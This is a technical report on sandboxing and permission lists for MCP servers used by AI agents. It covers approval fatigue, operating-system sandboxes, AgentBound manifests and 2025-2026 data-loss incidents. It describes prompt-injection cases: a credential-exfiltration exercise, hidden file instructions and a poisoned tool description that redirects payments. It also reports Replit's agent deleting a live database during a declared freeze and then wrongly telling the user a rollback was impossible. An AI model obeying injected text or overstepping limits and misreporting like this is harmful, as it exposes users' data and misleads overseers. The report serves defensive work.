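Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes approval fatigue, in which users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%. A high rate does not prove inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether they notice danger.

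A controlled study Anthropic published in August 2026 gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. But even early on, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and showing fewer prompts would not by itself fix them.

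Developers may be more careful with their own files than paid testers are in an environment where nothing is at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making an automated alternative, auto mode, the default. In auto mode, a second model (the classifier) reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it labels dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one the tester had rejected.

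Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because the client doesn't need to ask about commands that cannot reach anything important. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how carefully people read the remaining prompts, and it is weak evidence about MCP. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands does not cover MCP servers, which still run directly on the user's machine.

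### When approval is worth asking for

The best argument for human approval is that the user knows what they meant. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local ones, and a path check or sandbox cannot determine which they meant.

Automated review also has trouble judging whether the user has consented to an action. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who read an approval prompt could have corrected that mistake. Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves rather than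 rely on auto mode.

The argument against relying on approval is that most people in the tester study missed even an obvious danger. Even an attentive user also has little information for judging a call if the prompt shows a path but not the data at stake.

Human approval works better as an addition to hard limits than as a replacement for them. If the server refuses operations it should never perform and a sandbox contains the rest, fewer calls need a person's judgement. For those calls, the prompt should name what the user would lose. One prompt listing 40 files is easier to consider than 40 separate prompts. If the agent is running unattended, the server should treat a missing answer as a refusal.

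## Running the server inside an operating-system sandbox

Approval prompts and server-side checks apply to a tool call before the server acts on it. An operating-system sandbox restricts the server's process, so it also covers files that the server opens without any tool call.

### Why the limit holds when the server is wrong

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which the kernel can refuse. In a sandbox, the user or the host sets the limits before the server's code starts. The server cannot lift them, and any program it starts inherits them.

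Suppose a file server has the prefix error that once affected the reference Filesystem server, and an agent requests `/work/app-old/notes.txt`. The server wrongly accepts the path and tries to open the file. If the sandbox grants access only to `/work/app`, the kernel returns an error. It would do the same if the server had no path check or had been written to steal files. The documentation for Gradion AI's code-execution software gives an example in which a filesystem MCP server allows a request for `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, but the server's sandbox blocks the read with the error "operation not permitted".

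A sandbox also helps when someone has fooled both the user and the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's requests had nothing to detect. Blocking access to the credentials file or to the outside address would have prevented the leak.

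### Containers

Linux namespaces give a container, such as the one in the Filesystem server's Docker set-up, its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. A folder on the user's disk appears in that tree only if someone has mounted it.

Containers slow the server only slightly but take some work to set up. The user needs Docker or similar software and an image containing the server and its dependencies. Each file also has two paths, one on the host and one in the container, and an agent that has other tools outside the container can mix them up.

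All containers on a machine share its kernel, including its network code, file system caches and memory allocators, as shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* points out. A flaw in how the kernel reads network packets therefore affects every container, and a malicious server could use it to escape its container. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the one that runs the user's computer.

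### Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. A small launcher lists the permitted directories, applies the rules to itself and then starts the server. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the rules bind the thread that applies them and its future children. The server therefore inherits them. Each file rule allows certain actions, such as reading or creating files, in a directory and everything below it.

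Landlock covers every file the process opens, whereas a server has to request the `openat2` flags on each call. The server needs no container image and keeps using the host's paths. Landlock's network rules filter by port number, so they can allow HTTPS traffic in general but can't limit it to one website.

How much Landlock can enforce depends on the kernel version. Vaughan (2026) gives version 5.13 as the minimum for file rules, and later versions added further rights. If the kernel does not support a right, the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page recommends that programs drop it and enforce the rest. Programs then keep working on old systems, but they may enforce less than their policy lists. The server still shares the host's kernel, along with anything the rules do not cover.

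Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a process from opening network connections or mounting file systems, but it cannot allow access to one file and block another, because the filter receives only the memory address of a path and not its text. For a file server, it mainly reduces how much of the kernel malicious code can attack. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, and a custom filter can block more. However, a stricter filter is more likely to break the server if an updated library starts using a blocked call.

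Products often combine these features. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. Vaughan's later account adds bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces for a single command without Docker or an image.

### Seatbelt on macOS and AppContainer on Windows

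Seatbelt is built into macOS, so the user has nothing to install. A launcher starts the server under a profile, a text file of rules about files, network connections and other system services. Seatbelt compares file rules with the resolved path, so a rule has to name `/private/tmp`, not `/tmp`.

Some programs fail under Seatbelt. Anthropic lists command-line tools written in Go, which may be unable to verify encrypted connections, and tools that open a browser for login. The browser logins fail because the sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages macOS programs use to control each other. Allowing them fixes the login but also lets the sandboxed program start other applications outside the sandbox. Even in the sandbox, the server shares the kernel and the user's account with everything else on the machine, as well as any system service the profile permits.

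On Windows, a program in an AppContainer can reach only the resources its capabilities grant. It runs at low integrity, a trust level that prevents it from changing more trusted objects, and it cannot inject code into more trusted processes. Microsoft (2023) recognises AppContainer as a security boundary. The developer lists the program's capabilities in a manifest, and the main difficulty is finding out which ones an existing program needs. Microsoft offers a profiler that lets the program run with low privileges, allows each access and logs the capability that access would have required. The program still shares the Windows kernel with the host.

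OpenAI considered AppContainer for Codex and rejected it. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a coding agent runs shells, package managers and other programs of its choosing, so nobody can list its needs in advance. Codex instead runs commands under separate Windows accounts with restricted write access and firewall rules, which require administrator rights to set up. The objection to AppContainer is weaker for an MCP server that handles files in two folders, because its developer can list what it needs. docs.rs' *landstrip* describes a tool that can start such a server in an AppContainer or under a restricted account.

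### Virtual machines and gVisor

A virtual machine has its own kernel. If a malicious server takes over that kernel, it still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine on the host. The virtual machine shares the physical hardware, the hypervisor and any mounted folders with the host. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than the alternatives, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

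Firecracker, a hypervisor designed to start small virtual machines quickly, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. The docs.rs page for *npxc* describes a tool that uses Apple's container software to run npm-based MCP servers in a Linux virtual machine. By default, the server has no network, an empty environment and a read-only system, and it can access only the files it is explicitly asked to read.

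A virtual machine can cause bigger practical problems than its start-up time. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

gVisor takes a middle course. It implements much of the Linux kernel's interface in an ordinary program, so most system calls from the server never reach the host's kernel. Anthropic puts the slowdown at roughly zero for pure computation and a factor of two for simple system calls, but at up to 10 to 200 times for work that constantly opens and closes files. A recursive search through a large project is work of that kind, so a file server may be one of the worse candidates for gVisor.

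### A file server with two folders and no network

The following entry in a client's configuration file starts the reference Filesystem server in a container. The server can write to `/work/app` but can only read `/work/reference`. Most of the options come from the hardened example in Anthropic's deployment guide.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
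        "run", "-i", "--rm",
        "--network", "none",
        "--read-only",
        "--cap-drop", "ALL",
        "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
        "--user", "1000:1000",
        "--memory", "512m",
        "--pids-limit", "100",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/work/app,dst=/projects/app",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/work/reference,dst=/projects/reference,readonly",
        "mcp/filesystem",
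        "/projects"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open so the client can send tool calls. `--read-only` protects the container's own system files. The next two options remove special privileges and prevent the server from gaining new ones. The numbers after `--user` must match an account that can write to `/work/app`. The memory and process limits keep a faulty server from exhausting the machine's resources.

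Docker does not copy the host application's environment variables into the container, and this command adds none, so the server inherits no access keys from them. The container also lacks the host's home directory, where many programs keep credentials. But the project folder may contain secrets, such as an `.env` file or a private key, and the server can still read them through a read-only mount. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

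For a permitted read, the agent calls the server's read tool with the path `/projects/reference/style.md`. The server checks that the path is inside `/projects` and makes a system call to open the file. The kernel looks the path up in the container's file tree, follows the mount to `/work/reference/style.md` on the host, and returns the contents.

Now the agent tries to correct the style guide by calling `write_file` with the same path. The server's check accepts this call too, because it treats both folders the same. The server then tries to create a temporary file beside the old one, but the kernel blocks this because the mount is read-only. The agent receives an error, and the style guide is unchanged. The same call in `/projects/app` would have succeeded, even if it had emptied a file.

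The container can block connections that the agent did nothing to cause. Suppose an update to one of the server's packages contains code that tries to send data to an outside address. The container has no outside network access, so both DNS lookups and direct connections fail. Legitimate tool calls still work because they travel through standard input and output.

The container also stops the symbolic link in the earlier example from exposing `/work/private`. If `shared` in the project folder points to that directory, the kernel looks for it inside the container, where it doesn't exist.

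### Why file limits alone do not prevent disclosure

A server has to read files to do its work, and if it has network access, it can send out everything it is allowed to read. File limits reduce what it can send, but in the example that would still be the whole project. If the sandbox limits only network access, the server could alter a start-up file in the home directory, and the next program to run that file would run it outside the sandbox, with full network access. Anthropic therefore considers a sandbox effective only if it restricts both file and network access.

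Many servers need some network access, for example to reach a ticket system. A sandbox can provide this through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections to approved addresses. In Anthropic's design for Linux, the sandboxed process can reach the network only through the proxy, which checks the requested hostname against a list.

The operating system has to enforce the network block. The first Windows prototype for Codex instead set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address. Many tools follow such variables, but a program can ignore them and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls this protection "only advisory". The finished version uses firewall rules. When the operating system enforces the block, a program that ignores proxy settings gets no connection. This can affect harmless MCP servers, because the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores those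 settings by default. From version 24, setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` makes `fetch` use them.

A sandbox that limits network access to a list of approved addresses can still let data out. By default, Anthropic's proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise its real destination. An approved service may also accept data from anyone. In one reported case, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to upload other files through Anthropic's own service to an outsider's account. The proxy worked as designed, because the service's address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials, and it now treats approving an address as allowing everything that the service can do.

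Keeping credentials outside the sandbox limits what a leak can expose. The proxy can add an access key to approved requests after they leave the sandbox, so the server never holds the key. For instance, with Docker's *MCP gateway*, the user stores the key for a remote server in the host's credential store, and the server's registration contains only a placeholder.

A server without network access can still contribute to a data leak, because its results go to the host, which sends them to the model provider. If the agent also has a server with network access, the agent can pass a file's contents to that server.

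### Which client sandboxes cover local MCP servers

Depending on the set-up, a product's sandbox may not cover its MCP servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access.

| Set-up | Are local MCP servers inside the agent's sandbox or their own? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | No |
| Claude Code started inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine | Yes, inside the agent's |
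| Claude Cowork | No, they run outside its virtual machine |
| Visual Studio Code with `sandboxEnabled` | Yes, each in its own, on macOS and Linux |
| Docker Sandboxes, with a local server from an image | Not inside the agent's; Docker starts the server on the host |

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, treats instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as four separate layers, and considers confusing them the most common cause of lost control. This confusion can easily happen with MCP servers, because a permission rule in Claude Code can block a tool call to a server while leaving the server itself able to open any of the user's files.

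Claude Cowork originally ran its MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit there, updates to the machine broke their dependencies, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as a local database. The company now treats a local server like any other software the user installs. Docker Sandboxes, which gives an agent its own small virtual machine, also starts local servers from an image on the host, according to Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation.

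Visual Studio Code added sandboxes for individual MCP servers in March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. A user turns one on by adding `"sandboxEnabled": true` to the server's configuration, along with lists of folders the server may write to and domains it may reach. The only control on reading is a list of forbidden paths, so the user has to think of every folder that should stay private.

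According to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*, turning on this sandbox also makes the editor approve the server's tool calls automatically, because the server runs in a controlled environment. That reasoning works for files outside the writable folders, but the agent can now overwrite a file inside them by mistake without anyone having seen the call.

For clients without such a setting, Anthropic publishes its sandbox runtime as a separate package. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and can wrap any program, including a single MCP server. The user puts `srt` in front of the server's start command and lists the permitted folders and domains in a settings file. The runtime is still a research preview, so the format of that file may change.

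By default, the runtime blocks the network and allows writes only to a few of its own directories. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that if the default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts with these defaults, so a successful start does not prove that it has loaded the user's settings. If the file exists but contains an error, the runtime does not start. On Linux, write permission applies only to paths that exist when the server starts.

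Read access needs separate attention because commands in Claude Code's own sandbox, which uses the same runtime, can by default read almost the entire computer, including files with credentials. A container exposes only the host files that are mounted into it, so it is easier to use when a server should have access to only two folders. The runtime is easier when the server has to work with the host's real paths and installed programs.

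### One sandbox for the agent, the server or the call

The simplest setup is to sandbox the whole agent. The command `srt claude` runs Claude Code, its file tools and its local MCP servers in one sandbox. But that sandbox has to permit everything that any of them needs. The agent must reach its model provider and write to its own configuration directories, so a file server in the same sandbox can also do both, although it needs neither.

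Write access to the agent's configuration files is particularly risky because a compromised session could add an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The runtime blocks writes to some of these files, such as `.mcp.json` at the top of the project, and Anthropic advises users to block the rest.

Giving each server its own sandbox comes closer to least privilege. The file server gets two folders and no network access, while the ticket-system server gets one domain and no project files. AgentBound, a research system, also restricts each server to a list of permissions. But someone has to write and maintain a policy for every server, and the tools within a server still share its access.

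A sandbox for each tool call could be narrower still. A call that moves one file would have access to only two folders, and only while it ran. Claude Code already limits network access for shell commands in a similar way. In auto mode, Claude names the extra hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does.

Limits can be set per shell command because each command is a new process. An MCP server usually keeps running between calls, so it would have to start a separate worker process for each call. If the server's own code sets the worker's limits, they protect against a faulty tool but not against a malicious server. If the host sets them from the call's arguments, injected text that influences the arguments also influences the limits. Per-call limits therefore need a fixed outer limit around the whole server.

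### Broad mounts, shared kernels and missing sandboxes

The easiest mistake is to grant too much access. A user who mounts the home directory to avoid errors gives the server every credential file in it. Access to Docker's control socket is worse, because a server that can control Docker can start a container with the whole disk mounted. Write access to start-up files, or to directories the user runs programs from, lets a server plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

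Containers, Landlock and Seatbelt all depend on a kernel without exploitable flaws, and virtual machines depend on the hypervisor in the same way. A hypervisor fix does not protect users of a sandbox product until the vendor ships it, and vendors do not always do so promptly. Vaughan reports that Arrakis had used the same hypervisor version for more than 471 days, and that the self-hosted version of e2b had gone 399 days without an update.

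Flaws also occur in the code that connects these standard parts. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that early versions of the runtime did not properly enforce the network limit under some policies. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. Anthropic likewise found across its products that established hypervisors and system-call filters held, while its own additions failed. A user can catch some of these errors by trying a harmless write and a harmless connection that a new sandbox should refuse.

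Neither Visual Studio Code's sandbox for MCP servers nor Claude Code's command sandbox runs on native Windows. Visual Studio Code's portable configuration format for MCP servers does not support sandbox settings, so moving a server's entry to that format removes the protection. Ubuntu 24.04 and later may need an extra security profile before bubblewrap can start. If Claude Code's command sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`.

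Users also switch sandboxes off, often because a legitimate task fails. Claude Code can offer to repeat a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the command runs again without a prompt if an existing rule always allows it. Administrators can disable these retries, but that setting applies only to shell commands. Codex's `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation. A user who has wrapped an MCP server in `srt` can unwrap it by deleting one word from a configuration file. Claude Code does not require a container, so an organisation that wants one around every server has to enforce it through device management.

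## Permission lists for servers and how well they work

A sandbox around a server needs a policy, but most users don't know which files and addresses the server has to reach. The developer does, and can ship the server with a permission manifest, a machine-readable list of the kinds of access the server needs, for a sandbox to enforce. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on popular servers. The figures below come from the paper's final version of July 2026, not the October 2025 preprint.

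### From general permissions to one folder

With AgentBound, the developer declares general permissions, such as reading files, the user specifies the folders and addresses they apply to, and a container enforces these limits. The 18 available permissions cover files, environment variables, processes, the network, devices such as the camera, and a few other resources, such as the clipboard. Bühler and colleagues derived them from Android's app permissions, leaving out those that only make sense on a phone.

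Suppose an agent has to document the code in `/work/app`. It reads the source files, looks up a library on the library's website, and writes the result to `README.md`. It uses the Filesystem server for the files and a second server, Fetch, for the website. The Filesystem server's manifest could look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads source files and writes documentation.",
  "permissions": [
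    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The manifest doesn't specify a folder, because the developer can't know where a user keeps code. The user supplies the details in a dialog when the agent runs the task.

| Server | Declared permission | What the user grants | How the container enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | Reading `/work/app` | Read-only mount |
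| Filesystem | `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` | Writing `/work/app/README.md` | Writable mount |
| Fetch | `mcp.ac.network.client` | Connecting to the library's website | Firewall rule |

The server starts with only these grants. If the agent requests a kind of access the manifest doesn't list, such as environment variables, AgentBound aborts the run.

In an example from the paper, an altered tool description contains instructions for the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. With these grants, the model could still empty `README.md`, but it cannot empty the source files because their mount is read-only. The Fetch server cannot reach the outside address.

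Granting a single file can also be awkward, because the reference Filesystem server needs to create a temporary file in the same folder, which is read-only here. The user would probably have to grant a small output folder instead.

### Why a list without "delete" may still allow deletion

Under AgentBound, a server can delete files in a writable folder whether or not its manifest lists `mcp.ac.filesystem.delete`. AgentBound's vocabulary separates writing from deleting, but its enforcement engine controls files through mounts, which are either read-only or writable. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an engine might treat the two as one permission. A user could therefore think that the manifest above rules out deletion when it does not.

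On Linux, Landlock could enforce the difference between writing to a file and removing one, since it has a separate right for each. A server with only the write permission could still empty a file. Preventing that would take a permission to create new files without changing existing ones, but AgentBound's write permission covers both. Stacklok's *Custom permissions* describes a similar format for ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in containers. The format lists readable paths, writable paths and network destinations, with no separate entry for deletion.

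### How well a language model can write the list

Because existing servers had no such manifests, Bühler and colleagues built a generator. One language model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, giving a reason for each permission. A second model, which can also read the code, merges the drafts into one. The researchers ran the generator on 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory. This cost $99.25, including a second run that used Android's permissions for comparison.

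| Permission | Share of the 296 generated manifests |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

The models inferred these shares from the servers' code, not from observing the servers as they ran. If the shares are roughly right, at least 57% of the servers need both file reading and network access, since the two shares add up to 157%. A server with both can leak private data. For most of these servers, then, the general list rules out little, and most of the protection comes from the user's choice of folders and addresses.

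The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers to check them. Seventy-one developers (about 74%) did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21 settled answers. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, and developers who reply may not be typical. The developers also reviewed only the general permissions, not the concrete folders and addresses.

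The developers objected mostly to excessive permissions. One said that the server used only web services and did not need to read local files. Another wanted to grant access only to the environment variables that the server used, which AgentBound already prompts the user for at run time. Some developers suggested separating required permissions from optional ones. buehler's *Request*, sent to the developers of the web-scraping server FireCrawl, shows why this would help. Its manifest includes permission to accept incoming connections, which FireCrawl needs only in an optional mode. Someone who runs FireCrawl as a local (stdio) server would be granting that permission unnecessarily.

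Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. They agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. This overstates the generator's accuracy, because it counts all 17 possible permissions for every server and most servers need only a few. Empty manifests would have matched roughly four fifths of the entries, assuming these servers resemble the full set. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the handwritten ones exactly. Another 14 differed by one permission, and the worst differed by four.

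In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generator left out a permission that the researcher had included. None of the developers who replied reported an omission, but they may not have looked closely for one. A missing permission is safer than an extra one, because AgentBound blocks whatever the manifest does not list. But a missing permission can also stop the server from working, and a frustrated user may then grant far more than the server needs.

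### Which attacks the limits stopped

For the first security test, Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to send out the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. When they blocked only the network, the server read the key but couldn't send it. When they limited its file access, it couldn't read the key.

In a test on 14 servers from two public collections of malicious and vulnerable MCP servers, AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight. It also stopped part of the attack on a ninth, which combined several kinds.

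| What the attack did | Result |
|---|---|
| Contacted an address the user had not approved | Blocked |
| Used files or commands outside the grants | Blocked |
| Changed the recipient of a payment made through another server | Not blocked |
| Changed a database query through SQL injection | Not blocked |
| Manipulated only the model, without touching files or the network | Not blocked |

In the payment attack, the description of a time-telling server instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The payment server would contact the same approved service, but with a different recipient in the arguments, so the request would stay within its permissions. In the SQL injection case, untrusted input changes the meaning of a query. The altered query also stayed within the server's permissions, because the server needed database access to work.

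Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevents all the tested attacks that target system resources and exceed the granted permissions. This is close to true by definition, so the tests mainly confirm that the container enforces the policy it receives. That policy was also favourable, because the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and one tester approved the concrete permissions. For the four servers in the first collection, they used manifests generated from the harmless originals. A malicious developer would instead ship a manifest that requests whatever the attack needs, and the tests did not measure how often users would refuse it.

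The container adds little delay. In the paper's table, it lengthened start-up by 89 to 321 milliseconds on a Mac and by 181 to 433 milliseconds on Debian Linux, averaged over five runs. These times exclude downloading and installing the server's package. Once a server was running, reading an environment variable, reading or writing a file, and fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian.

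### Network rules fixed at start-up

AgentBound installs the server's package while the container still has open network access. It then looks up the IP address of each approved hostname, adds a firewall rule for each address, and blocks all other traffic.

Web services change their addresses, so a long-running server may lose contact with an approved service until someone restarts the server. Approving one website also lets the server reach any unrelated websites that share its address. A container's mounts exist from the moment it starts, so code that runs during installation could read the granted folders while the network is still open. Installing the package beforehand, in a container without the user's folders, would prevent this.

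ToolHive sends outgoing traffic through a proxy that filters it by hostname, so a change in a website's IP address is less of a problem. According to Stacklok, this filtering works only for HTTP and HTTPS, and a server that needs a direct database connection has to run without it. ToolHive also applies the network rules only if the user starts the server with `--isolate-network`. Without that option, the server can connect to any website, even if its profile approves only one.

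### Requests for too much access

Developers have an incentive to request broad access, because a missing permission causes errors and an unnecessary one usually goes unnoticed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how permissions accumulate when developers add access for new features but do not remove it when they retire old ones.

One way to catch an excessive permission request is to compare it with the server's code. *MAP* (2026) makes this comparison for 254 repositories of MCP servers that use SQL databases. It counts a server as over-provisioned if the set-up instructions specify a higher class of privilege than the operations in the source code require. Huang and colleagues' method of drafting an access policy for each tool could serve the same purpose for file access. An automatic reviewer is less dependable when the server is malicious, because a language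 model that reads the repository also reads any text the attacker has put there to influence it.

Another check compares the grants with what the server has used. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, define a measure for this, the Authority Footprint Ratio:

|E ∩ C| / |C|

C is the set of effects that the user has granted for a task, and E is the set of effects that occurred. If the user grants reading from two folders, writing to a third and contacting one website, and the task only reads from one folder, then one of the four granted effects occurred and the ratio is 1/4. A low ratio over many runs would suggest which grants to remove, but a person would have to review the result because a rarely used permission may still be necessary. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured the ratio in deployed systems.

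They also criticise permission lists more generally, because a permission identifies the interface a server may use but not the effects of using it. Permission to send mail, for example, doesn't specify which mail. They list this as a gap in AgentBound, along with version drift, where a tool's behaviour changes after the user has approved it. Their model would describe each operation's effects in a signed contract tied to one version of a service, and would reject calls to any other version. Someone would have to write and maintain those contracts, and a false one would undermine the protection.

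### When to ask the user again

AgentBound asks the user again on every run about access that changes, such as which project folder to read. This keeps old permissions from staying in effect but adds to approval fatigue. AgentBound can import fixed access, such as the address of a server's only web service, from the manifest.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a permission manifest for a file server that includes a version, an expiry time and the publisher's signature. The expiry time would end permissions that the user has forgotten about. The signature would show who published the manifest, but not whether the requested permissions are reasonable. The paper presents the manifest only as an illustration and does not test it.

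Updates need a different rule from repeated runs. If a new version needs no additional access, the user can keep the old limits. If it needs more, the host should show what has changed and wait for approval. This applies to imported addresses too, because a developer could otherwise add a destination to the manifest without the user noticing.

### Adoption in registries and clients

As of December 2026, no major client or registry appears to have adopted AgentBound's format. Ecosyste.ms lists a separate package, agent-bound, that uses the same permission names. The official MCP Registry hosts information about servers and checks that publishers own the names they publish under. It relies on others to scan the code, so a manifest published there would be only the developer's statement.

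Permission lists in several other products differ in who writes them. ToolHive's registry supplies default permissions for each server, which users can override. Its maintainers have less reason than a server's developer to request too many permissions, but they have to keep up with every server's changes. In Visual Studio Code, users write the list themselves. A newer option in Microsoft's configuration format lets them block a folder such as `.ssh` for all sandboxed servers listed in a file.

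Docker's *MCP access policies* describes rules that company administrators write to control which servers developers may register and which calls need approval. According to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, these rules can also check a call's arguments, which a container's file and network limits cannot do.

Windows has a preview feature closer to AgentBound. A server's package lists the user's folders that the server needs, Windows prompts the user for permission, and the server runs under a separate account. But Microsoft applies the grant to the host application, not to the individual server. If a user lets a note-taking server read a folder, a weather server in the same host can read it too, and both can reach the internet. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* also requires a server's tools and their descriptions to match its manifest exactly at run time. This check,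 like a stored hash of the tool definitions, catches a changed description but not changed code.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* announced an early preview of a broader system in which developers define limits for an agent and Windows enforces them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, uses the system to confine the code it generates and runs.

MCP bundles, a package format for installing servers in applications such as Claude Desktop, may also get a list of file permissions. *Feature Request* (jqnatividad, January 2026) objects that every bundle with file access triggers the same installation warning, which says it will have access to everything on the computer. The proposed `filesystem_access` field would let a developer declare that a server uses only folders the user selects, and the client would then show a milder warning. The first version would not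 enforce the declaration, so a false one would be enough to get the milder warning, even though the current warning is accurate for a server that runs without a sandbox. The proposal leaves open whether an update that needs more access should prompt the user again.

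## Harm done through permitted operations

Permission lists, sandboxes and path checks determine whether a call is permitted, but not whether the user wanted it. If a file server may write to `/work/app`, an agent that misunderstands a request can use `write_file` to empty every file there, and neither the server nor the kernel will block these permitted writes. Similarly, AgentBound let a redirected payment through because the payment server had permission to make payments.

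Narrower permissions reduce how much an agent can damage through permitted operations, but they can't eliminate the risk. An agent that edits source code needs write access to source files, which also lets it ruin them.

### Data losses in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with the AI agent of Replit, an online development platform. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit used a single database for development and production at the time, so the agent could still write to the live data during the freeze.

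The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked, and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The company then gave development and production separate databases, which would have prevented the loss. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database would have enforced a freeze on the data.

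Days after the Replit loss, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and began moving the files. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file with the missing folder's name, according to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. Each file therefore replaced the previous one. Only the last file survived, according to the AI Incident Database, and the agent could not recover the others.

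The agent broke no rule, since Gupta had asked it to move these files. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes the model's output, which gave "security constraints" as the reason it could not search outside the project directory. If that was accurate, the limit on file access did not prevent the loss of the files, and it hampered the search for them. A move tool that refuses to replace an existing file, like `move_file` in the reference Filesystem server, would have returned an error at the second file. With a copy of the folder from before the session, Gupta could have restored the files.

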